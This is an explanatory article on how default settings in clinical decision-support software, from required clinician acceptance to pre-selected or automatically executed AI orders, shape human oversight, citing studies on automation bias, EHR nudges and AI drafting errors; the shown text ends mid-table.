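# Default settings for human control over AI outputs in clinical software

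## What the default decides, from AI output to clinical action

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient at the point of care. It usually reaches them through the electronic health record (EHR), the software they use to read and write notes and place orders. Older CDS follows fixed rules, such as warning a clinician when two drugs interact. Newer products use AI models to estimate a patient's risk, draft a note or propose a treatment. Both kinds ship with a default setting, which determines what the software does with an output unless a user or administrator changes it. By default, the software may hold the output until a clinician accepts it, hide it until someone asks for it, preselect it in an order form, or act on it automatically.

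Suppose a hospital runs a tool that suggests an antibiotic and a dose. A doctor on a night shift admits a 70-year-old man with a fever and suspected pneumonia. The tool reads his age, weight, kidney function, listed allergies and earlier laboratory results, and suggests piperacillin-tazobactam, 4.5 grams into a vein every eight hours. The drug is a penicillin, and the man is allergic to penicillin, but his allergy appears only in a scanned letter from another hospital, which the tool does not read. The doctor can catch the error by opening the letter or asking the patient. Whether the patient gets the drug depends partly on the doctor and partly on the default.

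### The path of one output

*CDS Hooks*, a technical standard from HL7, an international body that writes rules for exchanging health data, describes one version of the path from AI output to clinical action in detail. When a doctor reaches a certain point in her work, such as opening a chart or signing an order, the EHR sends details of the patient to the decision support service, which should answer in about half a second. The service returns one or more "cards", each with a one-sentence summary, an urgency label and sometimes suggestions.

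Besides advice, a suggestion can include a machine-readable action that creates, updates or deletes an entry in the record. For the antibiotic tool, this would be a complete draft prescription, with drug, dose and timing filled in, that needs only a click.

The EHR may or may not display the card. If it does, the doctor can accept a suggestion, dismiss the card (with or without a reason), or ignore it. Accepting a suggestion triggers the action, and a pharmacist and a nurse will usually handle the order before the patient gets a first dose. If the doctor ignores the card, the service that produced it receives no report, because the EHR reports only acceptances and dismissals.

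Version 2.0 of the standard added two shortcuts through this path, according to HL7's *Change Log*. A service can now flag one suggestion as recommended, and the EHR may preselect it. A service can also send "system actions", which never appear on a card and which the EHR may apply without the user. Some of the intended uses are administrative. For example, a contributor to HL7's issue tracker proposed using system actions to attach insurance coverage information to an order. But system actions have the same format as suggestions, so they could also contain a prescription.

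### Four settings for the same suggestion

Under **discretionary use**, the clinician decides whether and when to call up or apply the output. The antibiotic tool shows its suggestion only when the doctor presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she chooses a drug as she would have without the tool, so the patient avoids harm from a wrong suggestion but also misses any benefit from a correct one.

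**Required acceptance** means that an output changes no record, order or treatment until an identified clinician accepts it. The EHR holds the prescription as an unsigned draft, and the pharmacy does not act on it. If an emergency takes the doctor to another ward, the draft stays unsigned. The man gets no penicillin, but he also gets no other antibiotic until somebody orders one, and that delay is also harmful if his infection is severe.

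With **pre-selection**, the suggestion is already ticked or filled in, and it goes ahead at sign-off unless the clinician removes it. Suppose the doctor opens the admission form to order oxygen, fluids, blood tests and a chest X-ray, and the antibiotic line is already filled in. Her signature submits the whole form. To stop the penicillin, she has to notice the line, doubt it and clear it while she is probably thinking about the oxygen.

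The last setting is **act unless stopped**, where the software carries out the action and a human may intervene before or after. For example, the software activates a drug order, the pharmacy starts preparing the dose, and the doctor receives a notice with a cancel button. A more cautious version might hold the order for fifteen minutes first. In both versions, if the doctor doesn't read the notice, the order goes ahead and only the pharmacist and the nurse might still catch a mistake.

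### The output waits, or the clinician waits

People often confuse required acceptance, which holds back the output until the clinician accepts it, with **forced response**, which stops the clinician from working until they accept, edit or reject the output.

Requiring a doctor's approval and interrupting her work are separate design choices. A draft prescription in a list of unsigned orders does not take effect until the doctor signs it, but she may see other patients first. A pop-up that covers the screen stops her work until she responds, and it could concern an order that the software has already placed. A specification that requires only that "the clinician must review the suggestion" leaves programmers to guess which of these to build.

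An early draft of CDS Hooks had "hard-stop" as one of its urgency labels, but HL7 renamed it "critical" for version 1.0. The current label indicates how urgent a card is, and whether the screen locks depends on the EHR.

Locking the screen takes the clinician's time on every output, right or wrong, and can wear out the attention it is meant to secure. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgment in nursing, describes a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex, a pattern usually called alert fatigue. The scene is an illustration, not data, but it shows why a recorded click is weak evidence that a clinician reviewed the output.

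### Who sets the default, and why it matters if others can change it

The manufacturer decides which settings exist and which one the product ships with. The deployer, meaning the hospital or practice that puts the software into use, can change the settings the manufacturer has left open. An individual clinician can change only those the deployer has left open, and there may be none.

Two companies, the tool's developer and the EHR vendor, often share the role of manufacturer. Under CDS Hooks, the developer of the antibiotic tool can mark a suggestion as recommended or propose a system action, but the EHR controls whether the box is ticked or the action applied. The developer may not know whether its suggestion reaches the doctor already ticked or applied. For links that open an app without a click, HL7 asks for guardrails from both the developer and the EHR, and for further local control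 by the organisation using the service.

HL7's *Action Precheck Behavior* defines a yes-or-no field for items on an order form. "Yes" marks an action that users most often include, or should include, and the definition suggests that the EHR tick it by default "as a convenience for the user". Because "yes" can mean either what clinicians usually do or what they ought to do, a doctor who sees a ticked box cannot tell which reason applies.

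A setting that anyone may change still governs every case in which nobody changes it. Changing it takes someone who knows that the setting exists, has permission to alter it and has a reason to do so that day. The doctor at three in the morning may have none of these. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Take 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong. Let doctors attend to half of all suggestions, accept every right one they attend to, and catch 80% of the wrong ones. The results are:

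| | Right suggestions that take effect | Wrong suggestions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens without acceptance | 475 | 5 |
| Goes ahead unless removed | 950 | 30 |

The model and the doctors are the same in both rows. The only difference is what happens when a doctor does nothing, and it doubles the use of good suggestions while multiplying the use of bad ones by six. Which row is better depends on how much harm a wrong antibiotic does compared with missing or delaying the right one. The arithmetic also assumes that doctors pay the same attention under both defaults, and there is reason to doubt that.

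### Automation bias and its two errors

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion, or to take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research. Researchers later documented the same tendency in clinical decision support.

A **commission error** is acting on a wrong output. The doctor who signs the penicillin order because the tool suggested it commits one. A doctor who withholds a safe drug because of a false warning also commits one, even though the action is leaving something out.

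An **omission error** is failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a doctor does not ask a patient about allergies because the EHR shows no allergy warning. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI-based CDS, extends the idea to low risk scores. Clinicians may take a low score as active reassurance, whether or not they know how often the system misses cases.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both errors in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The students sometimes had correct alerts, sometimes none, and sometimes incorrect ones, which missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally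 wrong and gave them a drug reference to check against.

Without the alert system, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, but when the system wrongly gave no alert, the rate rose to 78%. False warnings led students to withhold a safe medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without the system.

These participants were students using simulated alerts, so the effect sizes should not be applied to practising doctors using an AI model. Experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If that holds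 for prescribing, the 80% catch rate in the invented example is optimistic.

### Placing the settings on a scale of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026) proposed five levels of clinical autonomy, from A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November 2026. The level depends mainly on who has authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises it for the particular case. This scale helps to locate the four settings, and the last two columns below apply it to the antibiotic tool.

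| Level | What the antibiotic tool would do | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Show kidney function and local resistance rates | Discretionary use, if the doctor has to call it up |
| A1, advisory decision support | Name a drug and dose, which the doctor orders herself | Discretionary use, if the doctor has to call it up |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order and hold it for authorisation | Required acceptance; pre-selection, with a doubt |
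| A3, bounded delegated action | Place the order itself, within fixed limits | Act unless stopped |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Start, adjust and stop treatment over several days | Act unless stopped |

The two most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At the first, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, software begins to prepare something that a system can execute. Beyond the second, the delegation boundary, software may execute without a human authorising that case at that time.

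Discretionary use can fall at more than one level because it determines only when the output appears. A tool that runs when the doctor presses a button can produce a sentence of advice or a finished order. If it produces a finished order, it belongs at A2.

Pre-selection is harder to classify. The doctor signs before anything happens, as at A2, but Liu and Liu also require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A signature at the foot of a form with a dozen lines explicitly authorises the form, but it is an informed decision about the antibiotic only if the doctor read that line, which the EHR does not record. A pre-selected order can therefore be formally A2 but work much like A3 when the doctor is busy.

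The level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a product. The same tool could be at A2 for starting an antibiotic and at A3 for ordering the blood test that checks the drug's concentration two days later. Liu and Liu add that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their scale is a proposal, and they ask for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way. People seem likely to disagree about how to classify pre-selection.

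Other writers draw the main line in nearly the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical transition between advice and delegated execution. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order as different levels of agency. Legislators are beginning to use the distinction too. Utah, which has already let an AI system renew prescriptions, published a draft law in November 2026 that separates "assistive" systems from "directive" ones. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, an assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision", while a directive system acts before the provider's review, under an approved written protocol. Under United States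 device law, the test is instead whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

### "Human in the loop"

Hospitals and vendors often use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these settings. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work on health information systems, calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions* on human oversight. For example, a vendor of the antibiotic tool could use the phrase for required acceptance, for pre-selection, and, less defensibly, for an order that the doctor has fifteen minutes to cancel.

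AMIA's diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* limits "*in* the loop" to humans who approve an action before it happens. A human is *on* the loop when the AI acts independently while they supervise and intervene if needed, and *out* of the loop when the AI acts without human review. Under these definitions, the fifteen-minute window puts the human on the loop at best.

AMIA also proposes four loops in which people should have a say:

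- The design loop brings clinicians and patients into building and refining the tool.
- The clinical loop covers the point of care: who prompts the tool, how the output appears, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it.
- The governance loop decides which tools go into use and where, on what evidence and with what trade-offs.
- The learning loop covers monitoring and updates after deployment, including who answers for a model that changes.

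The default setting takes effect in the clinical loop, but the doctor rarely chooses it. People in the design and governance loops choose it months earlier, and they will not be present when the doctor opens the order form.

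## Pre-selecting the AI's suggestion

Hospitals pre-ticked boxes on order forms long before AI could choose which ones to tick. Typically, a committee decides that most patients admitted on a given form should have a certain test or drug, and the EHR then ticks it for all of them. Nearly all the evidence on pre-selection comes from fixed defaults like these. It shows that a ticked box can change clinicians' orders a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an AI model chooses which box to tick for each patient.

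### How far a ticked box moves orders

Telemetry, the continuous remote monitoring of a patient's heart, helps in a limited set of conditions, and hospitals often overuse it. At one large academic medical centre, the admission form for residents (doctors in training) came with telemetry already ticked. The hospital removed the tick in autumn 2017 because of high rates of inappropriate monitoring. *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering* reports that residents ordered telemetry for 76% of 266 patients in the 60 days before the change and 23% of 295 patients in the 60 days after. Telemetry orders hardly changed on two other admission forms that kept their settings, so a general shift in practice is unlikely to explain the drop.

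Rubins published the full study in 2019. It covered 1,163 patients and found a similar fall, from 79.1% to 21.3%, but could not determine whether the change affected anyone's care or safety.

Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, included the Rubins study in a systematic review of 24 "nudges" in hospital EHRs. A nudge changes how the software presents a choice but leaves every option open. The review left out pop-up alerts. Nine of the nudges changed a default, and all nine moved care in the direction their designers wanted, compared with 10 of the other 15. Some of the defaults that hospitals switched on had large effects:

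| Order ticked or added by default | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platelet count after a platelet transfusion | 7.0% | 59.4% |
| Hematocrit (a red-cell measure) after a red-cell transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% |
| Peak-flow breathing test for asthma | 18.8% | 55.9% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash on admission | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Admission weight for asthma | 79.2% | 94.8% |

The platelet result is the most convincing, because the researchers later removed the tick and orders fell back to 7.5%. As a group, though, these studies are weak. Most compare one period with another. Raban and colleagues rated none of the default studies as having a low risk of bias, and they excluded studies of machine learning.

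In this literature, an "improvement" usually means that clinicians placed more recommended orders or fewer discouraged ones, which may not make patients healthier. Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, reviewed 54 randomised trials of nudges, including alerts, in primary care. The nudges improved 30 of 38 descriptive measures, such as how completely clinicians document visits, but only one of seven clinical outcomes.

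### Effort, endorsement and inattention

Raban and colleagues give two reasons why defaults work. Rejecting a default takes effort, which they call an "effort tax", and clinicians may assume that whoever set it had a good reason. A third possibility is that clinicians don't notice the default.

Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, measured the effort of departing from a default. Two New York organisations changed their EHRs to fill in 12 pills, a three-day supply, on each new prescription for a short-acting opioid. A prescription that followed the guideline then took 9 keystrokes, and any other took 24. The researchers had no randomised control group, so they projected each organisation's earlier trend forward and estimated how far prescribing jumped when the default changed.

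At the academic practice, the share of prescriptions for three days or less rose from about 12% to 31%, with an estimated immediate increase of 11 percentage points. At the community health centre, where the share was already about 44%, the estimated immediate increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. The difference in keystrokes was the same at both sites, so effort alone cannot explain the results.

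Ancker and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, meaning that the health centre had less room to improve. The old forms may matter too. Some of the academic practice's forms had defaulted to 7 or 30 days, so the new default partly replaced worse ones, while the health centre's fields had been blank. The change still saved work at the health centre, where prescribers wrote almost the same number of three-day prescriptions in the six months before and after it (148 and 147), but with 63% fewer keystrokes.

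In this study, both organisations explicitly endorsed the new quantity by emailing their staff that it followed national guidance. Inattention is harder to detect, but it may help explain the results of the platelet study. If the tick had persuaded clinicians that the test was necessary, many would presumably have kept ordering it after the tick disappeared.

### A pre-ticked painkiller

A randomised trial better shows what happens when a pre-ticked option is wrong for the patient. In *Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia*, Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce doctors' reliance on opioids at three San Francisco hospital sites. They randomised more than 1,000 clinicians and followed 9,595 hospital encounters over a year. For half of the clinicians, the admission form had an NSAID already ticked. NSAIDs are anti-inflammatory painkillers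 such as ibuprofen, and they can be dangerous for patients with kidney disease or recent bleeding. The other clinicians had to choose an NSAID or indicate that the patient had a contraindication (a reason not to have the drug).

The trial therefore compared pre-selection with a forced choice. Clinicians ordered an NSAID in 43% of encounters when the box was pre-ticked and in 36% in the control group. Patients received one in 34% of encounters with the pre-ticked box and 30% in the control group. In an earlier trial, the same team had found that forcing the choice made no difference, as clinicians ordered NSAIDs for 22% of patients with or without it.

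Orders for patients with a known contraindication rose too, from 4.9% of all encounters to 6.4%, although a list of contraindications appeared directly below the order in both groups. The trial's counts also allow a calculation that separates the patients who should not have had the drug from the rest:

| Share of patients with an NSAID order | Clinician had to choose | Box already ticked |
|---|---|---|
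| Known contraindication | 18% | 25% |
| No known contraindication | 43% | 49% |

The tick raised orders by six or seven percentage points in both rows. Clinicians distinguished between the two kinds of patient, but the extra orders from the tick show no sign of that distinction. One would expect this if the tick mainly influenced clinicians who were not thinking hard about that line.

The trial found little measurable harm. In each group, the patient died in hospital in 1.5% of encounters. New kidney injury occurred in 9.5% with the tick and 8.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate of new gastrointestinal bleeding was 1.0% in both groups, but the difference was significant in the main statistical model, which accounts for differences between clinicians, and not in a simpler test, so this result is harder to interpret. The trial also found no clear benefit. Opioid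 use did not fall, and pain scores were slightly higher in the group with the tick.

After the trial, the hospitals changed the form so that the box starts unticked when the EHR can identify a contraindication. That removes some of the risk, but Bongiovanni and colleagues list contraindications they could not extract from the record, such as the need to watch a patient for fever while their white-cell count is low. Similarly, the pneumonia patient's penicillin allergy is in a scanned letter, so a rule that unticks the box for recorded allergies would leave his ticked.

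### One suggestion or several

A pre-filled line usually contains a single option. Designers could show alternatives beside it, but an older experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir suggested that this would backfire. In that experiment, 47% of physicians offered one alternative to an existing plan took it, but only 28% of those offered two took either, perhaps because the choice was harder.

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. In the study, 402 American primary care physicians read two cases online. In one, the physician was about to renew an opioid for back pain when an alert suggested an NSAID instead. In the other, the plan was to refer a patient with hip arthritis to a surgeon, and the alternative was to try another NSAID as well. Physicians who saw one alternative chose it in 44%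 of decisions, while those who saw two or more chose an alternative in 62%. The effect was larger in the opioid case (30.5% against 56.4%) than in the referral case (57.5% against 67.8%).

Random clicking could explain some of this, because a longer menu gives careless readers more alternatives to click. But if everyone clicked at random, the share choosing an alternative would keep rising as the menu grew, reaching 80% with four alternatives. In the opioid case, the share was 55% with two alternatives, 59% with three and 55% with four.

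The physicians in this trial were treating hypothetical patients, and no option was pre-selected. However, the existing plan worked somewhat like a default, and adding a second alternative made physicians less likely to keep it. An antibiotic tool might get a similar effect by listing two suitable drugs next to the one it has filled in. The trial supports this only for options that are about equally good, since all its alternatives were NSAIDs with similar risks and benefits. A later section covers United States device policy, which treats software that gives a single recommendation as a separate question.

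### From fixed defaults to AI suggestions

A pre-ticked box takes the same effort to untick, and is just as easy to overlook, whether a committee or a model ticked it. The evidence on effort and overlooking therefore probably carries over to AI, but the effect sizes may not.

A fixed default is the same for everyone, so clinicians can learn when it is wrong. A doctor who knows that a form always fills in the full adult dose can watch for patients with poor kidney function. An AI suggestion changes with the patient and may be wrong in a different way each time. A pre-ticked box also looks the same whether a hospital committee or a model selected it. The committee has at least considered the order for that group of patients, but perhaps nobody has considered the model's selection for that particular patient.

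Pre-ticking may also be less useful if clinicians already accept most good suggestions. In an older simulation described by Stanford Health Care, physicians used order suggestions from a machine-learning system in 98% of the cases where they were available, even though the system did not pre-tick them. If clinicians on a real ward accepted good suggestions that readily, pre-ticking would mostly lead them to accept more bad ones.

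Few trials so far have let software decide which patients get a default order, and the best-known ones use simple criteria. HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* describes one by Courtright's team, in which the EHR ordered a palliative care consultation (specialist help with symptoms and planning in serious illness) unless the clinician cancelled it. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia. Across 11 US hospitals, the default raised the share who got a consultation from 16.6% to 43.9%, but it did not shorten hospital stays overall. Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders, yet more than half of the patients still went without a consultation, perhaps for lack of staff.

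Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced disease. They chose patients using a score that added up risk factors from national guidelines, not a machine-learning model. Each week the score picked out patients with upcoming appointments, and a member of the research staff checked their charts to remove mistakes. In the clinics with the default, the clinician then got a message and had 48 hours to opt out with a reason. If the clinician did nothing, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit. This default is closer to "act unless stopped" than to pre-selection, since no clinician had to sign anything.

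In those clinics, 43.9% of patients completed a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% elsewhere. Among the patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% elsewhere. Quality of life did not improve, although about half of the follow-up surveys were missing.

Clinicians opted out for only 10.5% of patients, which Parikh and colleagues take as a promising sign that the default was acceptable. Courtright drew a similar conclusion from the low cancellation rate in the hospital trial. But a clinician who never opened the message would be counted the same as one who read it and agreed. The patients, who had to give the nurse an answer, declined 37% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable because patients had their own reasons for refusing, but a clinician's not opting out is weak evidence of agreement.

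A trial called mPROVEN does use machine learning. According to the protocol by Gellad (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a model estimates each patient's risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months and updates the estimate weekly. The trial randomises 181 primary care practices to one of three arms:

- usual care
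- a flag in the patient's chart that shows elevated risk
- the flag plus prompts, one of which proposes naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses

The naloxone prompt appears when the clinician enters any prescription for a high-risk patient who has no recent naloxone order. "Order" is already selected, but it takes effect only if the clinician presses "Accept". The clinician can also dismiss or defer the prompt.

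The second arm should help separate the effect of knowing the risk from the effect of the prompts. The effect of the pre-selected answer will be harder to isolate, because the third arm also asks clinicians to justify risky opioid prescriptions. The naloxone results will come closest to isolating it. The main outcome is a score for safer prescribing, because 800 patients are too few to show a difference in overdoses. Gellad expects results by mid-2027.

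*A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) describes a trial under way at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals, in which the EHR instead asks clinicians whose patients are at high risk of death to choose between providing palliative care themselves and calling a specialist. None of these trials tests the simplest version of the setting, in which a machine-learning model pre-selects an order on a form and the order goes ahead when the clinician signs.

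### Defaults that nobody changed

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), an independent state agency, studied what happens when a default doesn't fit the patient. Its analysts searched incident reports from 2004 to early 2013 for the word "default". They found it in 487 reports, 324 of which concerned EHR default values (I Advance Senior Care, *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*).

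The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority classed 200 of these reports as wrong-time errors and 71 as wrong doses. Another 28 involved functions that stop an order automatically. A wrong-time error can occur when a doctor orders a drug that the patient needs now and the form fills in the time of the next standard medication round. In 168 reports, the analysts could tell where the wrong value came from. In 128 of those, someone had failed to change a default. In 19 others, the system had overwritten a value the user entered, so even an attentive clinician could end up with the wrong order.

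Few of the errors caused serious harm. HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors* mentions two that required treatment or another intervention. One patient got morphine too soon after the previous dose, and another got a default dose of a muscle relaxant that was higher than the prescriber intended. The counts cover only reported errors, not how many defaults worked as planned, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also leave out any incident in which nobody noticed that a default was to blame.

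Health Data Management's *Study Links Medical Errors to EHR Default Values* notes nine reports in which the default value needed updating to match current practice. AI suggestions can become outdated in the same way. A model trained on prescriptions from five years ago may keep filling in an antibiotic to which local bacteria have since become resistant. The suggestion may still look up to date because the model calculates a new one for each patient.

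Later incident data could be more complete. In 2015, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority added a question to its reporting form about whether health IT caused or contributed to the event, so analysts no longer have to rely on a keyword. However, the question covers all health IT, so a "yes" does not distinguish an AI suggestion from an ordinary default.

### When pre-selection fits, and signs that it is misfiring

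Pre-selection is easiest to defend when the suggested order is right for nearly every patient it is ticked for and a wrong order does little harm. A routine kidney blood test for patients on a certain antibiotic might qualify. The antibiotic itself is a poor candidate because a single wrong dose can cause a severe allergic reaction.

It also helps if the EHR can recognise common exceptions and leave the box empty for them, as the San Francisco hospitals now do. There should also be a real gap between what clinicians order and what they should order. Where they already order the right thing, a default may save keystrokes without changing many decisions, which can still be worthwhile if the default is safe. Someone has to be responsible for the default and review it when practice or the model changes. The form should show which values the software entered. The Pennsylvania analysts made this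 point about ordinary defaults, and it matters more when the values differ from patient to patient. Whether pre-selection leads to fewer total errors than another setting should be calculated separately, as part of the procedure for choosing a default.

Several patterns in ordinary order data suggest that a pre-selected suggestion is doing harm or has stopped getting any scrutiny:

- Orders rise as much among patients with a contraindication as among everyone else, as they did in the NSAID trial.
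- Clinicians almost never remove the suggestion, even in cases where a later review finds that it was wrong.
- More orders fail to reach the patient. In the NSAID trial, 20% of patients with an order had not received the drug by the end of the first full day when the box was ticked, against 17% when it was not. The researchers did not know whether patients had refused it or nobody had offered it.
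- Prescriptions cluster at the default value without any change in the average. In one study that Raban and colleagues reviewed, a default of 10 or 20 opioid tablets doubled the share of prescriptions for exactly 10, but the mean number of tablets stayed the same.
- Orders jump further than clinical need can explain. Raban and colleagues mention a hospital that reversed a change for this reason, after test orders had climbed to a level that was probably inappropriate.

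## Requiring the clinician to accept or reject

When acceptance is required, the antibiotic tool's penicillin order stays a draft until the night doctor accepts it. This leaves the decision to a named person who can examine the patient, ask him about allergies, and stop a wrong order before it reaches the pharmacy. The software also records who accepted the order and when, so the hospital can check this if something goes wrong.

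How much protection this requirement gives depends on what the clinician does before clicking. She may open the scanned letter and find the allergy, or she may glance at the dose and accept. The EHR records the same name and time either way. Measured rates of clinicians going along with wrong AI outputs range from 0.2% to more than half, and much of that spread comes from researchers using different denominators.

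### Which errors reviewers catch

Human review removes some errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

A smaller example suggests that invented details are easy to catch. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from drafts by a language model. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions, which may not have mattered much, since physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

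A doctor who has just seen the patient can easily spot an invented splint. *For the record* notes that reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The penicillin order is an error of this type, since everything on the draft is accurate but the allergy is missing.

Messages to patients show a similar pattern in real use. At Stanford Health Care, a language model drafts replies to patients' questions, and clinicians can use or discard the drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used a second AI system to check 1,570 of these drafts for errors. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft among the rest. Clinicians therefore filtered out many of the bad drafts, especially those that failed to answer the question or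 contained another patient's data.

The drafts that clinicians used slightly more often contained some subtler errors, such as failing to escalate an urgent problem or leaving out advice on when to seek further help. The differences were about one percentage point or less, so they reflect only a handful of messages. The AI checker was also unreliable. On 100 drafts, its detailed error labels exactly matched a physician's independent labels only half the time. The counts also describe drafts rather than sent messages, so clinicians may have corrected some of the errors. Still, Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern in advance, and it fits what the discharge notes suggest.

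AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, make many errors that reviewers need to catch. *One note in three* (2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes from three scribes already in use. The failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information and in invented details of the patient's identity. In telephone consultations, the scribes also recorded what the patient had said as physical examination findings. Allergy errors are a particular problem because a note the doctor accepts may later supply the allergy list used by an antibiotic tool.

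The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. They were AI models too, and changing only their instructions moved the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Catching such errors takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in draft patient messages can add to physicians' editing.

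Accurate drafts don't necessarily reduce the time clinicians spend on review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the text. Their reviews took as long as before, because they still had to verify everything they were responsible for. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox". The result also suggests that when a product saves clinicians a great deal of time on drafts, some of the saving may come from checking less.

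### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how time pressure affects experts. They asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. Participants first judged the images without AI, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

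In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), a participant who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate moved a participant from wrong to right. Judged by the threshold, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although participants' estimates came closer to the true percentage on average.

These reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each, but the countdown seemed to make them worse. The reversed estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test that difference for statistical significance because there were so few cases. Across the whole experiment, participants relied more on the AI under time pressure, and this difference was statistically significant. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the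 AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

Nobody in the experiment judged the images a second time without the AI. People rarely give the same estimate twice on a task like this, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation rather than automation bias.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a randomised trial. Pathologists adopted a wrong AI output that made their diagnosis worse in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. This rate is low more because the AI was rarely wrong than because the pathologists checked carefully. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so the 12 harmful adoptions were 10% of those. Some of the other 108 may be readings that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

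In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper measured false reliance over a narrower set of cases, the 48 in which the doctor had first been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35%.

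The highest figure needs the most care. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses in about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time, after statistical adjustment. But physicians who could not see the suggestion still arrived at the same wrong diagnosis 39% of the time. The cases were deliberately difficult, and many of them evidently misled humans and AI in the same way. The difference between 56% and 39% could be chance. (The company that makes the assistant employs at least one of the researchers, who also found that it improved accuracy overall.)

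| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung pathology trial | Harmful adoption of a wrong output, out of all assisted readings | 0.2% |
| Lung pathology trial | The same, out of readings where the AI was wrong | 10% |
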